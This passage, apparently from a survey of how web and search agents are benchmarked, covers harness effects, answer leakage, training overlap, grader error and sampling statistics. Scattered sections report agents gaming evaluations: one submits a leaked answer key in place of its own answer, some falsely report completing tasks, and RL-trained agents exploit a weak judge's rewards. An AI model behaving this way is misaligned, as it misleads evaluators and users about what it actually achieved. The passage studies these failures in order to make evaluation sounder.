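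Zhang and colleagues then searched for the best prompt for each model on the shopping task. They ran every model with each of these prompts, with eight attempts per question. The table shows the results for the untrained model and a three-prompt CHART model that had trained for slightly longer.

| Model | Prompt chosen for the untrained model (%) | Prompt chosen for the CHART model (%) |
|---|---|---|
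| Untrained | 41.8 | 34.7 |
| CHART | 49.0 | 45.0 |

Training appears to add 7.2 points if both models use the untrained model's prompt and 10.3 if both use the CHART model's. If each model uses the prompt chosen for it, the gain is only 3.2 points. The prompt search was imprecise, since the CHART model did better with the untrained model's prompt. Even so, changing only the prompts, with the same two sets of weights, changes the estimated benefit of training by a factor of three.

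The experiment covered one habit in one model, and Zhang and colleagues changed only the system prompt. Renaming the tools or changing the page format might cause larger or smaller losses.

### Common harness or native harness

These experiments show why it is hard to choose a harness for comparing a fine-tuned model with a frozen one. A common harness can handicap a model that was trained to work in another. Running each model in its native harness, the software its developer built or recommends, avoids that handicap, but the scores then reflect the quality of the software as well as the model.

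Suppose a small model with weights $\theta_1$ has the native harness $H_1$, and a large model with weights $\phi$ has the native harness $H_2$. The small model's lead in a native comparison is

$$S(\theta_1,H_1)-S(\phi,H_2)=\underbrace{S(\theta_1,H_1)-S(\phi,H_1)}_{\text{lead when both use }H_1}+\underbrace{S(\phi,H_1)-S(\phi,H_2)}_{\text{large model's change of harness}}$$

If the large model works better in its own harness, the last term is negative, and testing both models in $H_1$ makes the small model look better than it would in a native comparison. Testing both in $H_2$ can have the opposite effect, so using a common harness does not automatically make the comparison neutral.

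The case for native harnesses is strongest when the model and its software are inseparable. Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-1*, trained a 20-billion-parameter search agent whose harness stores its working memory. The agent can promote a document, remove one, or request a check of a claim against documents it has already found. A harness with only a search tool cannot carry out these actions, so the agent's score there would be a poor measure of how well it does its intended job.

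But native comparisons also favor whoever invests more in software. Guo and colleagues found that developers' own scores on coding tests are consistently higher than the best open-source results. The gap is 2–4% for Claude and Gemini models of the same generation, and the researchers attribute it to choices such as prompt design and extra computation.

Results from native harnesses can also fail to carry over to other set-ups. Jiang and colleagues report that Harness-1 found 58.4% of the evidence on BrowseComp-Plus and Tongyi-DeepResearch-30B found 38.1%. In tests by Vuong and colleagues, the Tongyi model found 68.7% to 85.4%, depending on the harness. The measures differ because Jiang and colleagues count only documents in the agent's final selection, but counting every document the agent encountered raises their figure for the Tongyi model only to 41.3%. The retrievers also differed, so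 Harness-1's lead over the larger Tongyi model may not hold in a set-up that suits the Tongyi model better.

The most informative test is to run both models in both harnesses. This takes four runs instead of two, and the extra runs show whether the winner changes with the harness. If the small model wins in both, its lead probably comes from its weights. If each model wins in its own harness, the result depends on the combination of model and harness, and neither score alone supports a claim about the models. A third harness that neither developer built would make the test stronger.

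Testers can't report both for finished products such as Deep Research, and adapting a harness can damage it, as may have happened to Tongyi's. Publishing the adapted code and the share of failed tool calls would help readers detect a bad fit.

If a team can run only one kind of comparison, testing each agent in its native harness is suitable for deciding which agent to use. To support a claim about a training method, the team needs to test the models in a shared harness, and preferably again in an unfamiliar one, because CHART's results show that a gain can shrink when the prompt changes.

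### What a fixed collection leaves out

A fixed collection makes all these experiments easier to repeat, but it removes much of what makes the web difficult. Chen and colleagues note that BrowseComp-Plus contains mainly text and doesn't cover interactive pages, changing layouts, multimedia or PDFs that the software couldn't convert. A stored collection also goes out of date, so it can't test whether an agent finds yesterday's announcement or notices that a newer page has corrected an old one.

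Nobody has checked every document against every question, so some useful documents have no label. An agent that finds the answer in one of them gets credit for the answer but not for finding evidence. This makes accuracy more reliable than evidence recall, the share of labelled documents that the agent found. The labels may also favour agents that use OpenAI's models, because o3 proposed most of the evidence and may have chosen pages that those models find easily.

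The collection also has an unusually high share of evidence documents. With 830 questions and an average of 6.1 evidence documents for each, up to one document in 20 is evidence for some question. Chen and colleagues tested the effect of size by expanding the collection to 9.8 million documents with pages from FineWeb-Edu, a large set of educational web pages. With Qwen3-Embedding-8B, Search-R1-32B fell from 10.4% to 8.3% and Qwen3-32B from 10.4% to 7.1%. This gave Search-R1-32B, the specialist, a lead of 1.2 points, but Chen and colleagues conclude that the larger collection doesn't change the overall ranking of agents and retrievers.

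Sharifymoghaddam, Gu and colleagues argue in *CMASS* (2026) that a small document collection built around a benchmark's questions is still a limited test. They moved questions from BrowseComp-Plus and three other benchmarks to ClimbMix, a set of 553 million documents that NVIDIA assembled for training language models. They kept a question only if ClimbMix supported every clue, which left 80 from BrowseComp-Plus, and they had to edit 43 of those.

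GPT-6.1 Sol answered 85.0% of the 80 questions correctly, Gemma 4 31B 27.5% and Qwen3.5-9B 16.3%. GPT-6.1 Sol missed 34 questions across all four benchmarks but solved 32 of them when Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues gave it the supporting documents. Finding the evidence was still the main difficulty, as it had been for GPT-4.1 in 2025.

Testing the best models is beginning to require harder document collections. GPT-5.4 scored 94.9% on BrowseComp-Plus in the CORE harness, which leaves little room for improvement. In the same harness, it scored 68.4% on an earlier 57-question version of the ClimbMix test.

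Results on fixed documents don't necessarily predict the ranking on the live web. In Liu and Zhu's tests, Tongyi DeepResearch trailed Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on BrowseComp-Plus but led it on the live web. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-5 scored 59.9% with Google's search service, closer to its 55.9% with BM25 than to its 70.1% with Qwen3-Embedding-8B. A team that claims its agent is better at searching the web therefore also needs a live test.

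## Audits for leaked answers and training overlap

A browsing agent can answer a benchmark question correctly without the long search the question is meant to require. The question and its answer may have been in the model's training data, or the agent may find them on the web during the test. Developers may also have trained the model on tasks or websites very similar to those in the test. These problems need different checks. When a paper compares a large frozen model with a small fine-tuned one, some of them raise the frozen model's score more and others raise the fine-tuned model's score more.

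| Source of the advantage | How researchers look for it | Side it tends to favour |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions in the training data | ask the questions with search turned off; look for matching text in the training data | the large model, which remembers more and whose training data is often secret |
| Answers found during the test | check the agent's logs, block the leaking pages and rerun | whichever agent searches longer or has fewer sites blocked |
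| Training tasks or sites that resemble the test | compare tasks and sites; test on unfamiliar ones | the fine-tuned model |

### Scores with search turned off

Chen and colleagues, who built BrowseComp-Plus, also tested each model on the questions without a search tool. The middle columns below show the models' scores without search and with the paper's strongest retriever. The last column is a lower bound, calculated from those scores, on the share of questions missed without search that the model solved with search.

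| Model | No search (%) | With search (%) | Missed questions solved with search (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.2 | 70.1 | at least 60 |
| o3 | 19.5 | 63.5 | at least 55 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.5 | 28.7 | at least 23 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9 | 35.4 | at least 33 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high effort | 3.1 | 42.9 | at least 41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.7 | 36.8 | at least 36 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.0 | 10.4 | at least 9 |
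| Search-R1-32B | 0.5 | 10.4 | at least 10 |

Excluding the questions that each model could answer from memory reduces GPT-5's lead over GPT-OSS-120B from 27 points to about 19, and its lead over the two 32-billion-parameter models from 60 points to about 50.

Chen and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have trained GPT-5 and o3 on BrowseComp, since the other models did much worse without search. Broad knowledge could also explain the gap. A model trained on enough text about an obscure film may be able to identify it from clues about its director's earlier career, even if the question was not in its training data.

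Some evidence favours broad knowledge over memorised answers. OpenAI's older model o1 scored 9.9% on BrowseComp without web access before the questions were public. The BrowseComp-Plus questions may also suit OpenAI's models, because Chen and colleagues dropped questions for which o3 couldn't find evidence. But neither point rules out memorisation.

New questions about equally old facts could show whether a model scores well because it has broad knowledge or because it has memorised the answers. A model with broad knowledge should do about as well on the new questions as on the originals, while one that memorised the answers should do worse. Researchers ran this kind of test for school mathematics, using a new question set called GSM1k, and found signs of contamination in many model families.

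The difference between broad knowledge and a memorised benchmark answer matters to someone choosing an agent, because only broad knowledge will help with other questions. Both are a problem for a claim about search skill, because the agent didn't have to find the answer.

Newer models can answer even more questions from memory. In *LiveBrowseComp*, MiniMax M2.5 got 44.5% of BrowseComp questions right without tools, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro got 20.4%. (These figures count a question as solved if any of four attempts was right, so single-attempt scores would be lower.)

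Models with search tools also rely on what they already know. More than half of their queries on BrowseComp-Plus used an idea that first appeared in the model's own reasoning rather than in a retrieved page. When the testers removed every document that supported the right answer, six models averaged 6.2% with search, compared with 26.1% without it. MiniMax M2.5 scored 8.0% with search and 44.5% without it. The agents apparently gave up correct answers they couldn't confirm, or were misled by irrelevant documents.

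A no-search run can miss this kind of help, because a model may have only a vague idea of the answer until a search confirms it. Deng and colleagues developed a more sensitive check while making training questions for FORT-Searcher. They recorded whether the model named the right answer before any retrieved page contained it. On questions from OpenSeeker, an existing training set, this happened in 20% of successful attempts. Those attempts averaged 50 searches or page visits, so a long search doesn't prove that the agent needed it.

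### Finding the answer key on the web

Benchmark developers often post their questions and answers online, and other people copy them. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) measured how often three of Perplexity's search agents found such copies when answering questions from SimpleQA, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. They logged every source and flagged an attempt if a source's URL contained both "huggingface" and the benchmark's name.

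The agents retrieved a flagged page for about 3.4% of HLE questions, 1.0–1.2% of SimpleQA questions and 1.9–4.2% of GPQA attempts. In one HLE attempt, an agent worked out its own answer, found a different one in a copy of the benchmark, and submitted the one it found.

On HLE, the agents were more accurate on flagged questions than on the rest, by more than 10 points for one agent and 20 for another. The flagged questions might have been easier, so Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face and ran them again. Accuracy on them fell by about 15%. Even if that means 15 percentage points, the effect on the whole HLE score is only about half a point because so few questions were affected, though that can still change the order of closely ranked models.

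The simple detector probably missed many leaks, since it couldn't detect copies on other sites or under other names. It could also raise false alarms, because for HLE it searched for the letters "hle", which also appear in "athlete".

In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for leaked answers across the web, mainly by testing the agent Tongyi DeepResearch on six sets of medical questions. They used a judge model to decide whether a retrieved page gave away the answer. On one benchmark that people had also checked, the judge found 83.3% of the real leaks and had no false positives.

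The problem was worst on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions that exam-preparation sites and forums often reprint. Tongyi DeepResearch found leaked answers to nearly a quarter of its questions. Across the benchmarks, when it found a leaked answer, it answered correctly more than 95% of the time.

Wang and colleagues also report that leaks raised scores by up to 4%, but the evidence for that figure is weaker. It comes from comparing the agent's score on 149 HLE questions (24.8%) with its score on those where no suspicious address appeared (20.8%). The judge found an exposed answer for only three of the 149 questions, so copying those answers could account for at most 2 points of the gap. The rest could be because the questions with suspicious addresses were easier. On MedQA, another exam set, the agent did worse on questions with suspicious addresses (88.0% against 92.8%), perhaps because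 hard questions lead to longer searches and more chances to meet a leak. Han and colleagues avoided comparing questions of different difficulty by blocking the source and rerunning the same questions.

Leaked pages can help either side of a comparison. Han and colleagues found that Claude, Gemini and OpenAI models with their own search tools almost never retrieved Hugging Face pages, possibly because the tools couldn't read the site's dataset previews. A small open agent with a general page reader might find more. But closed agents can find leaks elsewhere. Gemini Deep Research opened pages with both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions. Training can also increase exposure to leaks, because an agent that learns to search for longer will open more pages than its backbone.

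### Anthropic's recheck of its BrowseComp scores

In March 2026, Anthropic rechecked Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp results with a better leak detector, according to the model's *System Card* (2026). In a run where several copies of the model worked together, the detector flagged 11 of the 1,266 answers as coming from benchmark material. In two cases, the model had recognised that it was taking a test. Anthropic blocked the leaking pages and reran the 11 questions. The model got eight of them right again, so the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Anthropic made similar corrections for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

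| Model and set-up | Answers flagged | What Anthropic did | Score before (%) | Score after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, several copies | 11 | reran them; 8 still right | 86.81 | 86.57 |
| Opus 4.6, one copy | 3 | marked them wrong | 83.97 | 83.73 |
| Sonnet 4.6, several copies | 11 | reran them; 5 still right | 82.62 | 82.07 |
| Sonnet 4.6, one copy | 9 | marked them wrong | 74.72 | 74.01 |

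Marking flagged answers wrong is harsher than rerunning the questions. If Anthropic had done this for the first row, the score would have fallen to 85.94%, even though the model could solve most of those questions without the leak. Rerunning is fairer, but it can also lower a score by chance, since a model doesn't always solve the same question twice.

These corrections are too small to affect a comparison with an agent that scores 10 points lower, but they could change the order of the leading models, some of which are only a few tenths of a point apart.

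Anthropic already had a blocklist and an earlier detector, so the new detector was used to find leaks that had got past them. The small corrections don't show how much leaks would raise the score of an agent without such protection, so a team that reports a BrowseComp score without checking its logs can't assume its correction would be as small.

### Practice questions modelled on BrowseComp

Developers of small search agents often train them on synthetic questions that resemble BrowseComp's, as Deng and colleagues did with FORT-Searcher. This gives the model practice with the test format without giving it the answers. The frozen model may have had similar practice, but its developer may not disclose this.

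Deng and colleagues removed training examples that shared runs of words with test questions. Only about 0.01% of the data matched, or four examples in 40,000. This makes it unlikely that many test questions were copied into the training set, but the filter can miss two differently worded questions about the same subject. Such misses are more likely here because the questions use indirect descriptions in place of exact names and dates. Comparing the answers and source pages of the two sets would be a stronger check.

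Practice with the format may explain some of FORT-Searcher's gains. Without context management, training raised its scores on BrowseComp-ZH by 16.4 to 25.8 points, depending on the model's size. On Xbench-DeepSearch, another Chinese search test, the gains were only 3.0 to 4.3 points, but the untrained models already scored about 80% there, which left less room for improvement.

### Training on the test's own websites

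Lù and Reddy's model practiced on WebArena's own sites, and its training tasks refer to real users, products and code repositories there. It may therefore have learned facts that help in the test, as well as the sites' layout. A separate group of people wrote the test tasks, and Lù and Reddy label WebArena, unlike the other benchmarks they used, as a familiar environment.

The method in *SynWeaver* (2026) uses the test sites more directly. It builds a map of each site and generates training tasks from it. The map of WebArena's GitLab copy, for instance, has 153 page states and 214 transitions. For the WebArena test, the developers chose one task from each template so that near-identical tasks wouldn't count several times. They also tested the agent on 388 WebVoyager tasks, after removing those that overlapped with its training.

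Some train/test splits have very similar tasks on both sides. *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (2025) tests on 165 WebArena tasks and trains on the other 647, although it notes that the full set contains many similar tasks. Many test tasks probably share a template with a training task. A frozen model that has never trained on these tasks is at a disadvantage.

Training data from other sources can overlap with the test too. *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026) compares its own agents, which practised on rebuilt websites that aren't in the tests, with agents trained on ADP, a collection of existing data. ADP clearly helped a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, especially on Online-Mind2Web. The paper attributes this to overlap, since ADP includes data from Mind2Web, the older benchmark from which Online-Mind2Web took many of its tasks. That is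 plausible, but ADP is a rival dataset, and retraining the model without the overlapping examples would test the explanation better.

The usual defence against training overlap is to test on unfamiliar websites. *WebGym* (Bai and Taymanov, 2026) collected nearly 300,000 tasks for training agents and tested them only on websites that never appeared in training. This is better evidence of general skill than a score on familiar sites. But a new site may run on the same shop software as one in the training set. The base model may also have learned about the site before fine-tuning, just as a large frozen model may have learned GitLab's menus from the public documentation.

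### Which remedies help

Blocklists are the easiest remedy to add to an existing benchmark. In *Glasseek*, Pang, Su and colleagues (2026) released one that blocks dataset pages on Hugging Face, code repositories on GitHub and addresses that contain a benchmark's name. It also filters search queries and results. Some of the leaks they found came from earlier agents' records of their own solutions. Publishing an agent's logs lets others check for cheating, but it can also expose the answers to later agents.

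A blocklist can't cover every leaked copy, and it may remove pages an agent has good reason to read, such as the GitHub page of the program a question is about. It also has to apply to every model being compared. If a team blocks leaks for its own model but takes a rival's score from a run without blocks, the rival may have an unfair advantage.

Other barriers are easy to get around. Some datasets contain a canary string, a unique piece of text that helps developers exclude the file from training, but Han and colleagues found copies of HLE and GPQA with the string removed. Requiring permission to download a dataset fails once anyone with access posts a copy.

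Limiting a search to pages from before the benchmark's release doesn't reliably prevent leaks. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues tested two search engines' date filters on forecasting questions. The filtered results still directly revealed the answer for 41% of questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo.

Private questions protect against both memorised answers and leaked pages, as long as they stay private. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 illustrates this. Anthropic first said that it had trained the model only on the public training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, a reasoning benchmark, then corrected this to say that it had also used public test puzzles. The reported scores remained useful because they came from a semi-private set that Anthropic had not used for training. However, outsiders can't check private questions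 for mistakes, and testing a closed model usually means sending the questions to its developer.

Asking about recent facts is a more open alternative. Each of the 335 questions in *LiveBrowseComp* depends on a fact, such as a newly disclosed software flaw, published in the 90 days before the benchmark was built. Without search, all the models tested scored below 2%. With search, 11 large models scored 28.0% to 43.2%, which is 25 to 40 percentage points lower than on BrowseComp.

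People solved about 30% of the questions on both benchmarks, so *LiveBrowseComp* attributes the agents' drop to the loss of remembered knowledge. But Pang and colleagues' 9-billion-parameter agent also fell by about 30 points, from 61.6% to 31.3%. A model that small probably remembers far fewer answers, so the new questions may also be harder for agents for another reason, such as poor indexing of recent pages.

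The small agent's 31.3% is still within the range of the large models' scores, although the harnesses differed. This score is better evidence of its search skill than its BrowseComp score, because remembered answers help little on *LiveBrowseComp*. But the benchmark's questions and answers are now public too, so its developers will have to keep replacing them. Even with fresh questions, agents that have practised on questions in the same style keep an advantage.

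Finding overlap between training and test tasks requires access to the training data. Pang and colleagues released all of theirs, so anyone can search it for test questions. Deng and colleagues note that the training data isn't fully disclosed for most of the agents they compared with FORT-Searcher, and developers of closed models rarely disclose theirs. Outsiders are therefore more likely to find overlap in an open model, even if a closed model has just as much.

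## Errors from grading and from small samples

A benchmark score is the share of attempts that a grader accepted on one set of tasks. It can be misleading if the grader made mistakes or if the tasks and runs happened to suit one agent. Testing on more tasks reduces the effect of luck but does not correct the grader's mistakes.

### Three kinds of grader

Exact matching compares the agent's answer with a reference answer, usually ignoring differences in capitalization and punctuation. It works for a bare name or year but often fails on full sentences. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) describes a WebArena task that asks for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. The reference answer is "Acadia National Park", and the checker rejects an answer that gives the same name in a sentence about Portland.

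A programmatic state check looks at what the agent changed, as when WebArena's program reads the newest forum post. A judge model instead reads a record of the attempt, such as the actions and screenshots. Judging a record is harder than comparing two short answers, as judges do on BrowseComp, because there is often no reference answer and the judge has to infer what happened.

None of these methods helps if the reference answer is wrong. One BrowseComp question writer confused two people with the same name, so an agent that identified the right person would have been marked wrong.

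### Strict rules and lenient judges

Lù and colleagues collected 1,302 attempts by four models on five web benchmarks, and six experts on web agents labelled the attempts as successes or failures. A second expert also labelled GPT-4o's WebArena attempts and agreed with the first label on 89.3% of them. Lù and colleagues then compared the experts' labels with those from the benchmarks' own rules and from 12 judges.

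The rules were too strict. The experts agreed with 83.8% of the rules' acceptances (the precision), but the rules accepted only 55.9% of the attempts that the experts considered successful (the recall). The most precise judge, based on GPT-4o, was too lenient. It accepted 83.1% of the real successes, but 30% of the attempts it accepted were failures.

The table shows how this affected WebArena scores. All three graders assessed the same attempts.

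| Agent | Experts (%) | GPT-4o judge (%) | WebArena's rules (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1 | 64.1 | 30.8 |
| GPT-4o | 42.3 | 50.0 | 25.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3 | 52.6 | 29.5 |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4 | 27.6 | 18.4 |

The experts scored the closed model GPT-4o 9 points higher than the open-weight Qwen2.5-VL, but Qwen2.5-VL scored higher under both the rules and the judge. The percentages imply that each model was graded on 78 tasks, so 9 points is only seven tasks, and a larger test might have ranked the models differently. But the choice of tasks can't explain why the graders disagreed, because they graded the same attempts.

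A grader's mistakes would do less harm if they affected every agent equally. Suppose a grader accepts a share $s$ of real successes and a share $f$ of failures. An agent with a true success rate $p$ then gets the score

$$q = sp + f(1-p)$$

Suppose a grader accepts a fraction $s$ of successful attempts and a fraction $f$ of failed ones. If $s$ and $f$ are the same for agents A and B, whose true success rates are $p_A$ and $p_B$, the gap between their scores is $(s-f)(p_A-p_B)$. This is smaller than the true gap but has the same sign, as long as $s > f$. The WebArena results show that $s$ and $f$ can differ between agents. The rules passed 24 of Claude's attempts, while the experts passed 43. For Qwen, the rules passed 23 and the experts 26.

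*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) argues that a judge's error rates depend on the attempts it reads, so testers can't generally measure them on one agent and apply them to another. It recommends checking a random sample of attempts and, when the agents' order is uncertain, reporting a range of possible ranks for each. Nobody has yet tried the full procedure on real agent tests.

Judges often mark failed tasks as successes because they rely on the agent's account of what it did. In one of Lù and colleagues' examples, an agent tried several times to apply a search filter, failed, and wrote that it had succeeded. The judge repeated the claim. In another, the user asked the agent to buy a box of cereal. The agent found the right one and stopped without buying it, but the judge credited it with the purchase.

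### WebJudge and the size of a lead

Xue and colleagues designed an automatic judge called WebJudge. It first lists the task's requirements, such as the location and rating in a restaurant search. It then scores each screenshot from 1 to 5 for relevance and keeps only the highest-scoring ones, so that a long attempt doesn't produce too many screenshots for the judge to process. It bases its verdict on the requirements, the selected screenshots and the list of actions, and doesn't use the agent's closing message.

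To validate it, Xue and colleagues compared its verdicts with the human grades for six agents on Online-Mind2Web. The table shows the average agreement across all six agents and the scores of the two best.

| Grader | Agreement with people (%) | Claude Computer Use 3.7 (%) | Operator (%) | Operator's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 56.3 | 61.3 | 5.0 |
| WebJudge with GPT-4o | 83.6 | 59.7 | 71.8 | 12.1 |
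| WebJudge with o4-mini | 85.7 | 47.3 | 58.3 | 11.0 |
| WebJudge-7B | 87.0 | 48.7 | 59.0 | 10.3 |

WebJudge with GPT-4o scored all six agents 3 to 11 points higher than human graders did. WebJudge with o4-mini scored all six lower than the human graders did, as did WebJudge-7B, a version in which a small trained model selects the screenshots. In all three versions, Operator's lead over Claude was more than twice as large as in the human scores. A judge can therefore agree with people on about 85% of attempts and still greatly misestimate the gap between two agents.

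In the BrowserForge table, Tang and colleagues compared their own model's WebJudge-7B score with human grades for two rivals, Operator and Browser Use. In the results above, WebJudge-7B scored Operator 2.3 points lower than people did and Browser Use 5.7 points lower. The difference in graders therefore probably put BrowserForge at a disadvantage.

Newer judges also make errors. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), GPT-5.6 Terra judged attempts at desktop tasks and agreed with people on 90.5% of 4,390 individual requirements. It passed 11.8% of the attempts, the same share as people did. *StructAgent* (2026) used a WebJudge-style judge based on Qwen3.5-27B, which agreed with people on 129 of 150 attempts, wrongly accepted seven and wrongly rejected 14.

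High agreement can be easy to achieve when most attempts fail. In *When Web Agents Finish but Still Fail* (2026), a judge with access to the reference answers agreed with people on 48 of 50 cases. But people had marked 43 of the 50 as incorrect, so a judge that rejected everything would have agreed on 86%. The paper's judge accepted six of the seven correct answers and only one incorrect one, which is more useful to know than the overall agreement.

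### Better rules and broken tasks

Well-written program checks can be more accurate than a judge. *OpenComputer* (2026) gave both the same checklist for 120 computer tasks. The program checks matched the human verdict on 113 tasks, and the judge matched it on 95. The programs could read an application's exact state, while the judge had to infer it from partial evidence, such as a small part of a terminal window. WebArena's low recall therefore comes more from its particular rules than from a weakness of all program checks.

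Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, re-examined 150 attempts that five benchmarks had marked as failures and concluded that 15.3% of these verdicts were wrong. In WebArena, 5 of the 23 attempts re-examined had been correct. In AssistantBench, which uses the open web, 5 of 23 tasks were broken, for example because the search engine returned an error and its replacement required a CAPTCHA. Dong, Ma and colleagues found no wrong verdicts among 24 attempts on WorkArena, which checks the records in the software directly.

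Five out of 23 is 22%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 42%. The audit also covered only recorded failures, so it can't show how often failed attempts were scored as successes.

### Training and testing with the same judge

Grading errors are more likely to be unequal when one model was trained with a judge's rewards and the frozen model it is compared with was not. Reinforcement learning makes whatever the judge accepts more likely, including behavior it accepts by mistake. If the judge tends to accept an agent's claim that it has submitted a form, training can teach the agent to make that claim even when it is false.

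Suppose a trained model and a frozen one both really complete half their tasks, and the judge accepts 90% of the successes from each. If it accepts 10% of the frozen model's failures and 25% of the trained model's, their scores are

$$0.9\times0.5+0.10\times0.5=50\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.9\times0.5+0.25\times0.5=57.5\%$$

The trained model appears to lead by 7.5 points even though the two are equally good.

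Yang and colleagues saw a strong form of this problem while developing OpenWebRL. When they used Qwen3-VL-8B as the training judge, the model they were training earned higher rewards but did much worse in evaluation. They noticed because the evaluation didn't rely on the same weak judge; if it had, rewards and evaluation scores could have risen together.

Their main model was trained on GPT-4.1's verdicts. They also trained an 8-billion-parameter judge to imitate GPT-4.1, and it agreed with GPT-4.1 on 89.8% of 500 attempts. That agreement shows that the small judge is a good substitute for GPT-4.1, but it doesn't show that either judge agrees with people. The agents trained with the two judges averaged 68.3% and 68.4%, though both agents could have learned to exploit the same weaknesses in the judges.

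Lù and Reddy also used a judge, Gemini 3 Pro, to choose training examples, but their WebArena scores come from the benchmark's own checks. Any habits that Gemini 3 Pro happens to rate highly would therefore help the student less in the test. MolmoWeb 2's scores on Online-Mind2Web are less reliable in this respect, because GPT-6 Luna provided both the training rewards and the test grades.

A judge from another developer would help, but different judges can share a weakness, such as trusting the agent's own account of what it did. The best check is for people to grade a random sample of both agents' attempts without knowing which agent made them.

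### How far luck can move a score

Even a perfect grader would give a somewhat different score on another set of similar tasks. If an agent's true success rate is $p$ and a test contains $n$ independent tasks, the standard error, or typical size of the random error, is

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For the difference between two agents tested independently, it is

$$\text{SE}_{\text{diff}}=\sqrt{\frac{p_A(1-p_A)}{n_A}+\frac{p_B(1-p_B)}{n_B}}$$

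A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on each side of the measured value.

Lù and Reddy's 9-billion-parameter student scored 41.5% on 381 WebArena tasks, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 36.0%. Each score has a standard error of about 2.5 points, and the difference between them has a standard error of 3.5 points. The student's 5.5-point lead has a 95% confidence interval of −1.4 to 12.4, so the two models could be equally good. The intervals exclude zero for the student's 10-point lead over GPT-4o, which scored 31.5% (3.2 to 16.8), and for its 10.5-point gain from training (3.7 to 17.3).

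These intervals are probably too narrow because some WebArena tasks share a template. An agent that completes one version of a task is more likely to complete the others, so 381 tasks provide less information than 381 unrelated ones would.

The next table shows how large a lead must be for its interval to exclude zero, if both agents score near 50% and the runs are independent.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Lead needed (points) |
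|---|---|---|
| ClawBench | 153 | 11.2 |
| Odysseys | 200 | 9.8 |
| Online-Mind2Web | 300 | 8.0 |
| WebArena test split | 381 | 7.1 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 830 | 4.8 |
| BrowseComp | 1,266 | 3.9 |

Halving the lead needed to tell two models apart requires four times as many tasks. Sampling errors are smaller for scores near 0% or 100%, but even at 92% on BrowseComp, two models need to be about 2 points apart to be distinguished. The top six models on that benchmark are within 1.7 points of each other.

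OpenWebRL-4B's 3.3-point lead over the 235-billion-parameter Qwen model on Online-Mind2Web has an interval from about −4 to 11 points. On the 595 tasks of WebVoyager, its 7.7-point lead has an interval from 2.5 to 12.9, which is stronger evidence that the small model did better in that set-up. MolmoWeb 2's 1.5-point lead over Claude Opus 4.6 on Odysseys has an interval from −8 to 11, so it is almost no evidence of which model is better.

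### Comparing agents task by task

The formula for independent runs ignores useful information when both agents attempt the same tasks. Two agents often both solve the easy tasks and both fail the hardest ones. Only the tasks on which they differ show which is better. If A alone solves $b$ tasks and B alone solves $c$, the standard error of A's lead is

$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

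In the WebArena example, the student solved 158 tasks and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 137. If their successes were unrelated, the student would solve about 101 tasks that Claude failed, Claude would solve about 80 that the student failed, and the standard error would again be 3.5 points. If instead those counts were 51 and 30, the standard error would fall to 2.3 points, and the interval for the same 5.5-point lead would run from 0.9 to 10.1. Readers can't tell from the total scores which case is true, so papers should publish the result of each task.

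*Dynamic Harness Search* (Sagar, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares SHIFT, which builds a new harness for each question, with an earlier method called Trace. Both methods used Gemini 3.5 Flash and ran three times on six benchmarks. Sagar and colleagues averaged the three results for each question, then used a bootstrap to estimate the uncertainty in SHIFT's lead. They drew questions at random with replacement, recalculated the lead, and repeated this 20,000 times. The middle 95% of the recalculated leads is the 95% confidence interval.

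SHIFT led by 7.2 points on average across the six benchmarks, with an interval from 4.4 to 9.9. On GAIA, where the test had only 51 questions, it led by 15.0 points, with an interval from 5.9 to 24.8. The formula for independent single runs would give a wider interval, from about −4 to 34. Averaging three runs accounts for part of the difference in width. SHIFT did better than Trace on 19 questions and worse on seven. If the methods were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 3% of the time.

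Paired comparisons can also detect small effects. On 500 HotpotQA questions, SHIFT lost 1.5 points when it could choose only tools, not agents or instructions. The paired interval for the loss runs from 0.1 to 3.1 points. The formula for independent single runs would have given a margin of error of almost 6 points.

A bootstrap over questions misses anything that affects a whole run. Trace's three GAIA scores had a standard deviation of 12.6 points, but if chance affected each of the 51 questions independently, it would typically be 7 points or less. Something may have helped or harmed performance on many questions at once, but three runs are too few to be sure or to measure the effect.

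### One attempt, several attempts and votes

Papers can turn repeated attempts into a score in several ways. Pass@1 is the share of tasks solved with one attempt each, and averaging several runs estimates the same quantity with less noise. Pass@k needs only one success in $k$ attempts, so if an agent solves task $i$ with probability $p_i$, its expected score is

$$\text{pass@}k=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right]$$

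Consider an invented agent that answers half the questions correctly 90% of the time and the other half 30% of the time. Its expected score depends on the method and, for majority voting, on whether the wrong answers agree:

| Method | Expected score (%) |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 60 |
| Average of five attempts | 60 |
| Vote among five, wrong answers always the same | 58 |
| Vote among five, wrong answers all different | 77 |
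| Pass@5 | 92 |

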